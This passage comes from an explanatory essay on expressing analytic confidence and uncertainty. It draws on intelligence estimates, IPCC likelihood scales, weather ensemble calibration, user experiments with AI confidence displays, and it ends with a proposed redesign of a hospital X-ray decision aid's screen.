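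It didn't end the confusion. NIU reports that most agencies agreed on three levels but not on the criteria for them, and that analysts seem to default to "moderate". A deeper difficulty is that both judgments depend on the same facts, so better sources usually make an analyst surer of both the answer and its basis.

In 2002, before the rule existed, a National Intelligence Estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that this could have meant a 90% probability, or a 60% probability on which most analysts agreed. The judgment was wrong, and much of it rested on a shared assumption about what Saddam Hussein would do. Michael Morell, a former senior CIA official, later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was not rigorously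 asking themselves how confident they were.

### Three meanings of analytic confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single confidence level mixes up three properties of a judgment.

*Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst assumed beforehand. A doctor may tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it, or because a long series of tests came back clear. The probability could be the same in both cases, but only the tests are evidence about her. In principle, an evaluator could measure this reliability by comparing the analyst's opinion with the one the analyst would hold after starting with no leaning; the smaller the gap, the more reliable the evidence.

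*Range of reasonable opinion* is how far apart informed people's probabilities could be. Climate scientists can run rigorous simulations and still disagree because they use different data or models. Conversely, an analyst with a strong prior belief may see no room for disagreement even though she has little evidence.

*Responsiveness to new information* is how much the probability might change with further study, given the time and money available. For example, an estimate of the chance of a US-China war by 2030 is speculative and open to dispute, but another month of study would hardly change it, so there is little reason to wait.

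Each property is a different aspect of second-order uncertainty. An aid's spread comes closest to the range of opinion, but it measures disagreement among five networks trained on the same films. The aid described earlier that gives every patient a 0.10 probability of pneumonia has no spread, even though its evidence about the individual patient is as unreliable as it could be.

### Near-certainty with low confidence

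In spring 2007 US intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Analysts matched its windows, doors and ducts to satellite images and concluded that it was a nuclear reactor. A year later, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials explained to reporters what they had told President George W. Bush.

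| Judgment | Confidence level when Israel bombed the site |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was meant to produce fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

The officials believed all four. The building had no power lines to carry electricity out and was poorly suited to research, so they saw no use for its plutonium except in a weapon. But they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a weapon. One official said that a low confidence level was "not more or less sure" than a high one and only showed how much evidence there was.

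The reporters found this hard to accept. Just after the officials said they believed the reactor was for weapons, one reporter asked whether they had told the Israelis they had "low confidence" in that judgment. The reporter took the phrase to mean doubt, but the officials had used it to mean a shortage of physical evidence.

Bush, however, acted on the distinction. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Michael Hayden, then CIA director, who recalled telling Bush that the site was part of a weapons programme ("Of course it is") but that he could say so only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike. Israel destroyed the building that September.

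In the earlier treat-or-wait calculations, the quality of the evidence made no difference once the probability was fixed. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this for classical decision theory, but they argue on ethical and political grounds that a government owes evidence to the people it uses force on, much as a criminal court does. They add that Bush lost little by waiting, because the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material. But officials said in the briefing that the reactor could have started up within weeks or months, so there was much less time to destroy it before anyone loaded the fuel.

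NIU calls this kind of combination "nonsensical". Its example is an analyst who writes that a fictional country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then adds that confidence is low. The al-Kibar officials said something very similar, but it made sense because by "confidence" they meant the reliability of their evidence. The objection is stronger if confidence means the range of opinion, because near-certainty leaves little room for disagreement.

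A decision aid that reports only spread therefore can't convey what Hayden told Bush. It could display "0.97 ± 0.01" because of a general pattern in its training data, even with almost no evidence about this patient.

### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the reported answers. The leader of the CIA's search team said 95%, Morell said 60%, most people were near 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on 50/50.

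Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have averaged the estimates he was given. Treating 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% as equally credible gives 69%. The lowest figure came from a team told to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight, and leaving it out gives 78%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that the range of estimates pulled Obama towards 50%, because people often fall back on even odds when a question is complicated.

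Averaging is right only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Morell said they had, and that they differed because of their experience. He remembered the Iraq estimate. A footnote in the paper describes two analysts who start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Their average, 35%, would be too low because each has evidence the other lacks. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply the initial odds of 1 to 19 by about 8 and 13, which gives a combined probability of 84%.

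The paper mainly proposes that analysts give one probability and state how much it might change. It describes three situations that all start at 70%. If a raid gains 1 when bin Laden is there and loses 1 when he isn't, raiding at 70% is worth 0.40. The last column shows how much waiting a month would add in each situation, before subtracting any harm from the delay.

| Situation | What analysts might think in a month | Value of waiting |
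|---|---|---|
| No new information to come | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally probable | 0 |
| Small shifts | 0% (a 5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) | 0.05 |
| Possible proof | 0% (a 15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) | 0.15 |

Waiting has no value in the first row because the raid remains worthwhile whatever the analysts conclude. This fits what Obama did. When officials first told him about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By spring they had tried every practical way of getting it, and each week of delay raised the chance that bin Laden would notice the surveillance or leave. In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty that had changed, and that it decided the matter.

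### Whether people can tell the three apart

To test whether officials use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals, mostly military officers, at the US National War College in 2016. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, the researchers randomly varied the stated probability that the hostages were in a compound (60% or 75%), whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed much, and whether more investigation could change their estimate.

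A higher probability, less disagreement and less expected change each significantly raised support for acting. The effect of more reliable evidence was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Expected change had its largest effect on the wish to gather more information, as the researchers had predicted. The table shows average support for delay on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Analysts' views | More study could change the estimate | More study would change little |
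|---|---|---|
| Substantial disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Little disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among analysts raised officials' support for delay by 0.70 points when further study couldn't change the estimate, but made no significant difference when it could. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule, but it is hard to see what the officials hoped to gain, since waiting doesn't help if the estimate won't change, however much the analysts disagree. Perhaps the officials thought new information might still turn up, or disliked acting on a disputed number.

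Even so, this is better evidence that people respond to a second judgment than Marusich's experiment with ranges was, because the officials could favour delay. They also read a plain sentence about each property instead of interpreting a graph.

The second experiment tested whether untrained people can make these judgments themselves. One thousand online participants each estimated the probability of ten political events, such as Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 election. They then rated, on five-point scales, whether they could defend the estimate with reliable information, whether reasonable people could differ, and whether further study could change their answer. (The paper dates the survey to June 2017, presumably a slip for 2016.)

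Participants gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. The differences depended on the question, so they weren't just noise. People thought they had unusually little reliable information on whether al-Qaeda's leader would be killed or captured. They thought Obama's future approval rating was unusually open to disagreement, and that further study was unusually unlikely to change their view on whether Congress would pass gun control.

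Neither experiment measured accuracy. The officials' scenarios were fictional, and the researchers didn't check whether the novices' better-founded estimates were closer to the truth. On the Clinton question, participants said that their evidence was unusually reliable and that they were unlikely to change their minds. She lost. One result proves nothing by itself, but people can distinguish the three properties and still misjudge all of them.

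### Probabilities that nobody scores

The likelihoods themselves may be inaccurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the estimates were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. About 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain throughout. Asking for words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference.

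These were quick survey answers, and considered analysis may be better. The same article cites a study in which 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, but most security agencies don't collect the data that would show who needs it. One reason, according to Dhami (2018) in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, is that Canadian analysts resisted giving numbers, partly because managers could use them to score the analysts' performance.

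### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC summarises climate research for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how author teams should express uncertainty. A team rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to choose a confidence level on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It may also use a likelihood term when it can quantify an outcome. Some of the words also appear in the American directive with different meanings.

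| Term | US intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

The panel's ranges overlap, so a "very likely" outcome is also "likely". Its guidance also has a safeguard that the American rules lack. Authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so readers should get no probability when the basis is weak.

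The separate rating for evidence matters most for judging agreement between models. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from changingclimate.ca, explains that evidence is most robust when several independent lines of high-quality evidence are consistent. Agreement alone isn't enough for high confidence. By that standard, five networks trained on the same films show high agreement but provide only one line of evidence. The combined confidence level loses some of this information, though. "Medium confidence" could mean that good studies conflict or that a few weak ones agree, and a reader would want to respond differently to each.

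IPCC authors don't all use the scales as intended. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of experts who had written for the panel. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts and followed it more often. The experts' confidence rose more with the quality of the evidence than with agreement. Confidence levels also affected how the experts read likelihood terms, as they gave wider probability ranges for a term paired with "medium confidence" than for one paired with "high confidence". Their ranges only partly matched the official ones.

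*Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) counted the terms used in three special reports and interviewed report authors. It found that the use of confidence terms had kept growing and that authors disagreed fundamentally about how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. Ordinary readers also had trouble with the likelihood terms in the experiment described in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports*. They gave numerical values to the terms in sentences from the 2007 report, and their numbers departed significantly from the official ranges even when they had the guide in front of them.

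Critics also doubt that the labels add much. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement reads like "we think that". Another problem is that the same likelihood term can rest on two different kinds of number. Some of the panel's likelihoods come from classical statistics, where 95% describes how often a method would succeed over many repetitions, and others are Bayesian probabilities of the outcome itself.

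One reply is that the framework is sound but needs clearer instructions. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* takes this approach for studies of climate policy. Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment gives this reply some support, since novices distinguished similar ideas without training. But they answered three plain questions, whereas the panel's authors must combine evidence and agreement into one label.

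### How weather forecasters check spread

A weather centre runs its forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs 50 such forecasts and one unaltered control, on a grid of about 9 km. If 35 of the 50 predict rain, the raw probability of rain is 70%. If their temperatures for Friday average 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, that spread is a range for the temperature itself, like the "7.0 ± 2.0 days" in the hospital example and unlike the "± 0.01" beside a diagnosis.

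Forecasters can therefore compare the spread with what happens. In a good ensemble, the real temperature behaves like one more run. The squared error of the average forecast should then equal the variance between the runs when averaged over many days. (The exact figure is $1 + 1/M$ times the variance for $M$ runs, which is only 2% more with 50.)

Suppose that on five days the spread was 1°C and the errors were 3, −3, 1, −1 and 0. Their squares average 4, so the typical error was 2°C. On five other days the spread was 3°C and the errors were −4, 3, 2, −1 and 0. Their squares average 6, so the typical error was 2.4°C.

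| Days | Spread | Typical error | Spread divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low spread | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| High spread | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| All ten | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Over all ten days the ensemble looks perfect, but on the low-spread days, when people would trust it most, it understates its errors by half. A real check needs far more than ten days, and it also has to group days with similar spread, because an overall average can hide this problem. Forecasters also count how often the real temperature falls outside all the runs. With 50 runs this should happen on about 4% of days, and a much higher figure means the ensemble's spread is too narrow.

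AI ensembles now compete with physical ones. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, beat the European centre's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time in tests on 2019 weather. Its spread matched its errors about as well as the physical ensemble's did. The European centre put its own AI ensemble into operation in July 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over the physical one on some measures, including surface temperature. Its developers trained it with a penalty that is lowest when the runs scatter as much as the real weather does, which is possible because the training data contain the actual temperature.

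Daily checks don't prevent every shared error. In October 2023, about a day before the storm Otis reached Acapulco, the US National Hurricane Center still expected it to arrive as a tropical storm. Nearly all the computer models had forecast modest strengthening. Otis came ashore as a Category 5 hurricane, with winds of about 260 km/h. Because the models shared the same error, comparing them gave little warning of the rapid intensification.

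### What a decision aid can borrow

An aid that predicts a quantity can use the weather check unchanged. A hospital can group its length-of-stay predictions by spread and see whether those marked "± 2.0 days" are off by about two days. The check doesn't work for "pneumonia, 0.96 ± 0.01", because a patient's diagnosis doesn't show what the right probability was.

Hospitals also learn more slowly whether their readings were right. A weather station records the actual weather every day, whatever the forecast was. Suppose a hospital gets ten high-confidence, low-spread readings a day and eventually confirms one diagnosis in ten. It needs 400 days to collect 400 confirmed cases, and they won't be a fair sample, because doctors follow up the patients who fail to recover. Paying to confirm the diagnosis for a random selection of films would fix the bias but not the delay.

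Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of responsiveness suggests a quicker check. They point out that an analyst who expects her probability to rise next month should raise it now, so estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Suppose the aid gives each of 100 films a probability of 0.96, and every patient then has a blood test. Individual probabilities may change, but a good aid's average should still be about 0.96. If the average falls to 0.90, the first reading was probably overconfident, and the hospital finds out long before the final diagnoses arrive. The check assumes that the updated probabilities are sound, so it can't catch an error that remains after the blood test.

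Intelligence analysts can explain their uncertainty, but this practice is harder to carry over to models. The al-Kibar officials could tell Bush that they had found no plant for extracting plutonium, so he knew what was missing and what to look for next. ODNI asks analysts for such explanations, including the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it. A standard deviation across five networks provides no such explanation. A manufacturer could add part of it from its records, for example that only 40 of the training films showed children, but the aid can show this only if someone already knows that the patient's age matters.

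## Comparisons of display formats

A display can show the same uncertainty as a percentage, a frequency, a colour, a sentence or a shaded band. Several experiments have compared such formats, but none showed people how much separate models disagreed. The results are therefore a better guide to displaying confidence than spread.

### Percentages and frequencies in skin-cancer screening

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to classify 15 photographs of skin marks as benign or cancerous. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Each participant saw one of four displays:

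- the AI's answer alone
- the answer with the network's raw probability, such as 82%
- the answer with a calibrated probability, such as 72% for the same photograph
- a calibrated frequency, which stated that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

| Display | Did people switch to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher? | Switched from a right answer to a wrong one |
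|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | No | 8 of 18 |
| Raw probability | No | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated probability | No | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 |

Only the frequency display made people follow the AI's confidence, and it didn't stop them from accepting wrong answers. The four groups did not differ significantly in the last column (p = 0.72), though groups this small would reliably reveal only a difference of about 40 percentage points. (The paper's discussion puts the overall rate at 73%, but the counts add up to 46 of 86, or 53%.)

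The two results are compatible. Following the AI's confidence more closely helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and one of its three errors had a raw confidence of 0.94. In that case the AI classified a cancer as benign, though 86% of participants had classified it correctly before seeing the AI's answer. A display that leads people to trust high confidence makes such an error more harmful.

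The frequency display did better when a participant and the AI had made the same mistake. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the AI's answer. In these cases, their confidence rose by 13 points with the answer alone and by 10 with the raw probability, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency. Lower confidence rarely led anyone to reconsider alone, since participants who agreed with the AI changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases. It might lead someone to ask for a second opinion, which this experiment didn't offer.

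It isn't clear why the frequency display worked. The sentence applies the calibrated confidence twice, because 51 is about 72% of 72. Someone who compares 51 with 72 gets the right figure, 71%. Someone who compares 51 with the 100 at the start of the sentence gets 51%, barely better than a coin toss. At a confidence of 0.90 the sentence would contain 90 and 81, and at 0.60 it would contain 60 and 36, so this misreading widens a 30-point gap in confidence to 45 points. The display may have worked by exaggerating differences in confidence rather than by making them easier to understand. Participants who saw it did not report understanding their display significantly better than participants who saw the other displays.

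Cao and colleagues did not include a group with uncalibrated frequencies, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of calibration. Calibration alone made no visible difference, but it changed the displayed number by only about 8 points on average.

### Colours, labels and sentences

A colour-coded display depends on where the designer sets the boundaries between colours. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), a study at RWTH Aachen University, 104 people acted as customer service staff and chose replies to ten emails. An AI ranked eight ready-made replies to each email. Half the participants saw a decimal number beside each reply, and half saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

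| Email | AI's first choice (wrong) | AI's second choice (right) | Right answers with decimals | Right answers with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| IX | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The decimals did better on email VI and the lights did better on email IX. In email VI, the red light probably put people off the right reply. In email IX, both replies were yellow, so people had to read them and decide, while the decimals favoured the wrong one. Across both emails, people answered correctly 81% of the time with the decimals and 86% with the lights. Moving the boundary between red and yellow below 0.24 might have removed the lights' disadvantage on email VI.

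The evidence is thin, because it comes from two emails that everyone saw in the same order. The paper also confuses email VI with email IV in one place. Email IV had a similar gap in favour of decimals, which Markus and colleagues can't explain. They found no significant difference in how demanding the task felt to people.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared percentages, labels and sentences in a much larger experiment, but measured opinions rather than decisions. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence, such as one stating that plant experts agree.

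People trusted answers with a label very slightly more than answers with a percentage (p = 0.033), but more trust isn't an improvement when many of the answers are wrong. They rated the combination of sources and a sentence highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer. Across the formats that showed confidence, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. Lowering the displayed confidence from 85% to 30% therefore seems to have had little effect on what people believed.

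Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the display format no longer affected their trust, but an operator has to decide before getting that feedback.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what an AI's "confidence" means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. An operator who read "0.96" that way would see no reason to check the answer again.

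Small changes in wording can matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study by Sunnie Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while a similar sentence about "an uncertainty" was less effective. This fits Løhre and Teigen's earlier observation that the grammatical subject affects whether people attribute uncertainty to the speaker or to the world.

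### One score or many marks

A long answer from a language model can mix well-supported claims with guesses. A single score hides this, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw each word shaded according to its uncertainty. All participants saw the same answer text and could open links or search the web before deciding.

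| Display | Accepted the AI's right answers | Accepted its wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often overall, 73% of the time compared with 67% when no uncertainty was shown, possibly because most words in an answer are easy to predict, so a wrong answer with one shaded word looks mostly reliable. The shading can also mark a choice between two synonyms rather than doubt about a fact.

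By contrast, people who saw scores for each step became less confident in their own answers but also checked less. They opened links in 32% of cases and searched the web in 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. One participant who saw the scores explained that the AI had already summarised the key information.

The experiment compared complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of detail. The model itself stated the scores for the whole answer and for steps, while the shading came from word probabilities. The scores were often too confident, and showing bad estimates in more detail can't help much. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages did reduce reliance on wrong answers, but also made people reject more right ones.

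Sandia National Laboratories ran a series of experiments on a related problem: how the form and precision of uncertainty about the state of the world affect decisions. The summary of *The Impact of Specificity on Human Interpretations of State Uncertainty* warns of pitfalls in presenting this uncertainty and calls for more research, but doesn't recommend a level of detail.

### Uncertainty bands in nurse scheduling

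Most people in these experiments were not doing their own jobs. In October 2026, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues published *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, a study of 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom planned shifts. The participants used a prototype that forecast how much care a ward would need and how many staff would be absent. The first version showed a forecast line. The second added a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. The third added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened.

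After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. They also had to pick out certain days on the chart. The table shows their scores on this task from 0 to 1, with points lost for missed days and for wrongly chosen ones.

| Version | Confidence in decisions | Days that needed action | Days when the care forecast was most certain | Days when the absence forecast was least certain |
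|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5.00 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Line, band and past performance | 4.44 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The band significantly lowered confidence (p = 0.006). Showing past performance did not significantly restore it, but 4.44 isn't significantly different from 5.00 either, so the study can't show whether it helped. The third version always came last, and one participant mentioned feeling more confident by the third attempt, which could be due to practice.

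A planner ought to be less sure of a decision that rests on an uncertain forecast. But these planners lost confidence without being able to find the uncertain days, so they couldn't direct their caution to where it was needed. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. People made this mistake even after reading a note beside the chart explaining that width was what mattered.

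Some participants understood the band but didn't know how to use it. One asked what to do with the uncertainty, while another said an uncertain absence forecast would be a reason to plan for spare staff.

Rollwagen and colleagues also tested six pieces of scheduling advice with and without a short reason for each. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six either way. Eye tracking showed that the reasons drew attention to the advice and away from the schedule, whose typical share of viewing time fell from 71% to 64%. The reasoning diagram in the medical experiment had a similar effect, with extra information about the AI's answer replacing some checking in both cases.

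### Published guidance and training

Among their eight recommendations, Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing uncertainty bands with coloured risk categories, warnings above a threshold or details on demand. They also recommend worked examples, advice on what to do when uncertainty is high, and information about past accuracy. They based these ideas on difficulties they observed, but did not test the new designs. Their own display of past forecasts had no clear benefit, and the Aachen experiment gives a reason to be careful with coloured categories.

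Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a confidence score means and how the system calculated it. The interviews show why people need this explanation, but not that it would work. Warren and colleagues also suggest that chatbots understate their confidence, because trust fell further after answers marked as high-confidence. This is weak support, since people rated those answers as more accurate to begin with and their trust may have had further to fall. Understating confidence also has a drawback, since people in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues mostly rejected correct advice when it was labelled low-confidence.

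Cao and colleagues propose adapting the display to the person. In their experiment, older participants and those more familiar with statistics were more willing to switch to the AI's answer. This result was exploratory, and the experiment had 50 participants and did not include an adaptive display. Directive 203 has a rule that keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, which came from readers' complaints rather than a test of formats.

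Training could cover where people and the AI are each likely to go wrong, as well as how to read the numbers. In the skin-cancer experiment, participants had to learn five warning signs before they could start, but nobody told them about these likely errors. Before seeing the AI's answers, they recognised 79% of the cancers and 47% of the benign marks. The AI recognised two of the three cancers and ten of the twelve benign marks. Someone who knew this might trust the AI more when it contradicted a suspicion of cancer, but would also know that it had missed a cancer.

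Three cancers are far too few to base such advice on, and Cao and colleagues did not test it. A hospital could make the same comparison from its own records, using radiologists' first readings, the aid's answers and confirmed diagnoses. It could then show operators some of the aid's confident, low-spread errors during training. None of these experiments tested this training, but it is at least more specific than a general warning to be sceptical, which didn't improve performance in Peters and Scharlau's experiment.

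### Two numbers, one score, a category or no answer

The best reason to show two numbers is that they can lead to different next steps, such as a blood test when the film is ambiguous and a specialist's opinion when the networks disagree. The drawback is that people have to interpret the second number. Showing a distribution made no detectable difference in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. At high confidence, the spread is almost always small, so a small spread can look like confirmation.

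A merged score is easier to compare with a threshold. The average confidence already combines confidence and spread to some extent, because a dissenting network lowers it. A cautious designer might also subtract twice the spread, which would give ensemble A a score of 0.94 and ensemble B a score of 0.86. But a film on which all five networks gave about 0.87 would also score 0.86, and a specialist's opinion about which network was right would help much less for that film than for B. The merged score hides this difference and can't be read as a probability.

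The model's observed accuracy on past films with the same confidence and spread is a better single number, because it accounts for shared errors. But the operator still can't tell from it what to do next.

A category works well if its boundary is the point at which the decision changes. With the stakes used earlier, a green light above 0.9 would be enough for the operator to choose between treating and waiting. But if a patient's allergies raise the harm of unnecessary treatment from 9 to 19, the break-even point rises to 0.95, and a green light at 0.92 becomes misleading. The operator can't correct for this without seeing the number.

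Withholding the answer prevents people from following it. In a survey by LaRocco and colleagues, nearly half of the clinicians wanted to see only clinical data when an AI had seen too few similar patients. But a rule that withholds only uncertain answers would still show a confident, low-spread error, so it needs another trigger, such as a detector of unfamiliar films.

Even then, the benefit depends on how many films are unfamiliar. Suppose the aid is right on 98% of familiar films and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while a radiologist working alone is right on 90% and 80%. She follows the aid whenever she sees its answer. In the earlier example, where 2% of patients were unfamiliar, a good detector gave 17 correct alarms and 49 false ones per 1,000 patients. Withholding the aid's answer after each alarm gains about 5 right diagnoses from the correct alarms and loses about 4 from the false ones.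 If 30% of patients are unfamiliar, it gains about 75 and loses about 3.

A milder option is to show the model's answer only after the operator has given their own. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which such delays significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. According to Markus and colleagues, people found this approach more demanding and less pleasant.

### A new screen for the X-ray aid

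Rearranging "pneumonia, 0.96 ± 0.01" on the screen cannot reveal an error that all five networks share, so a better screen has to add information from outside the networks. The counts and film numbers below are invented for illustration.

A display can start by saying what the spread covers, replacing "± 0.01" with "Five networks gave 95% to 98%. They learned from the same films and can make the same mistake." This wording is based on the theory of shared error, and no test with people supports it. The explanatory note in the nurse-scheduling study failed, which suggests that a sentence may not be enough and that training would also have to explain what the spread covers.

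The second change replaces "0.96" with the record of similar readings: "The aid was right on 388 of 400 past films with this reading." The choice of number again rests on theory. The format has partial support from a test with people, in which the skin-cancer frequencies made them respond to differences in confidence. This sentence gives only one total, so readers can't compare the count with the wrong one. But it won't stop people from following the aid when it is wrong, as it was on 12 of the 400 films, and the same experiment found no sign that frequencies reduced that kind of mistake.

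Showing accuracy can also lead people to rely too much on an AI. In an experiment on detecting deception that Cao and colleagues cite, people relied more on an AI after seeing its accuracy, even when it was 50%, no better than guessing. The screen should therefore show the count next to a standard, such as "Treatment without further tests needs at least 90%." That line follows from the decision theory, but its effect on people is untested. If the hospital has a separate count for films from portable machines, the aid should use it for those films.

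Third, a warning about unfamiliar films gets its own line, with a reason if possible: "Unusual film: the patient is 6, and only 40 training films showed children." Tests of models support keeping this warning separate, because measures of distance from the training data can catch films that confidence scores don't flag. The only evidence from people is the clinicians' stated preferences. If unfamiliar patients are rare, most warnings will be false and operators may start to ignore them. A stated reason lets operators judge whether the patient's age matters.

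If there is no warning, the line should stay empty. A green tick for "familiar film" would look like another successful check, but in the earlier example, where 2% of patients are unfamiliar, it would raise the probability that the film is familiar only from 98.0% to 99.6%.

The last change is to say when to get a second reading. The film goes to a specialist if there is a warning that it is unfamiliar or if the spread is high for the confidence shown. If confidence and spread are both low, the patient gets a blood test. These rules come from the earlier calculations of what new information is worth. The planners asked what to do with uncertainty, which suggests that people need such rules, but nobody in that study tried them.

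| Film | Record and networks | Warning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | Right on 388 of 400 such films; networks gave 95% to 98% | – | Treat |
| Ensemble B | Right on 112 of 120 such films; four networks gave 99% and one gave 86% | – | Ask a specialist which is right, if there is time |
| Ambiguous film | Right on 103 of 200 such films; networks gave 49% to 53% | – | Blood test |
| Child | Too few past films to count | Only 40 training films showed children | Read the film before opening the aid's answer, then ask a specialist |

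These rules still let through a confident, low-spread error on an ordinary-looking film, so the hospital can send a random one in 20 of the first-row films for a second reading. At ten first-row films a day, that makes about 180 second readings a year. If the aid is right on 97% of these films, the second readings will find about 5 errors. If its accuracy has fallen to 88.6%, as in the earlier example of a changing patient mix, they will find about 21. The second readings protect few individual patients, but they show the hospital when the record on the screen is out of date. This follows from statistics, without an experiment on people, provided the second reader is good at spotting the aid's errors.

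The second reader shouldn't see the aid's answer first. The experiments with delayed answers give some evidence for this, since people relied less on wrong advice.

The display could fail if it is too long. One nurse complained of "far too much information" on a chart with only one line and one band. The display could show the record and the next step at first, and the networks' outputs after a click, though showing details on demand is another untested recommendation.

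A hospital could test the screen by letting operators request second readings and counting how many errors those readings find. If the aid is right on 97% of a set of films, second readings of films picked at random from that set will find about 3 errors per 100. If operators using the new screen pick films from the same set and the second readings find no more errors than that, the screen hasn't helped them spot the aid's confident mistakes.
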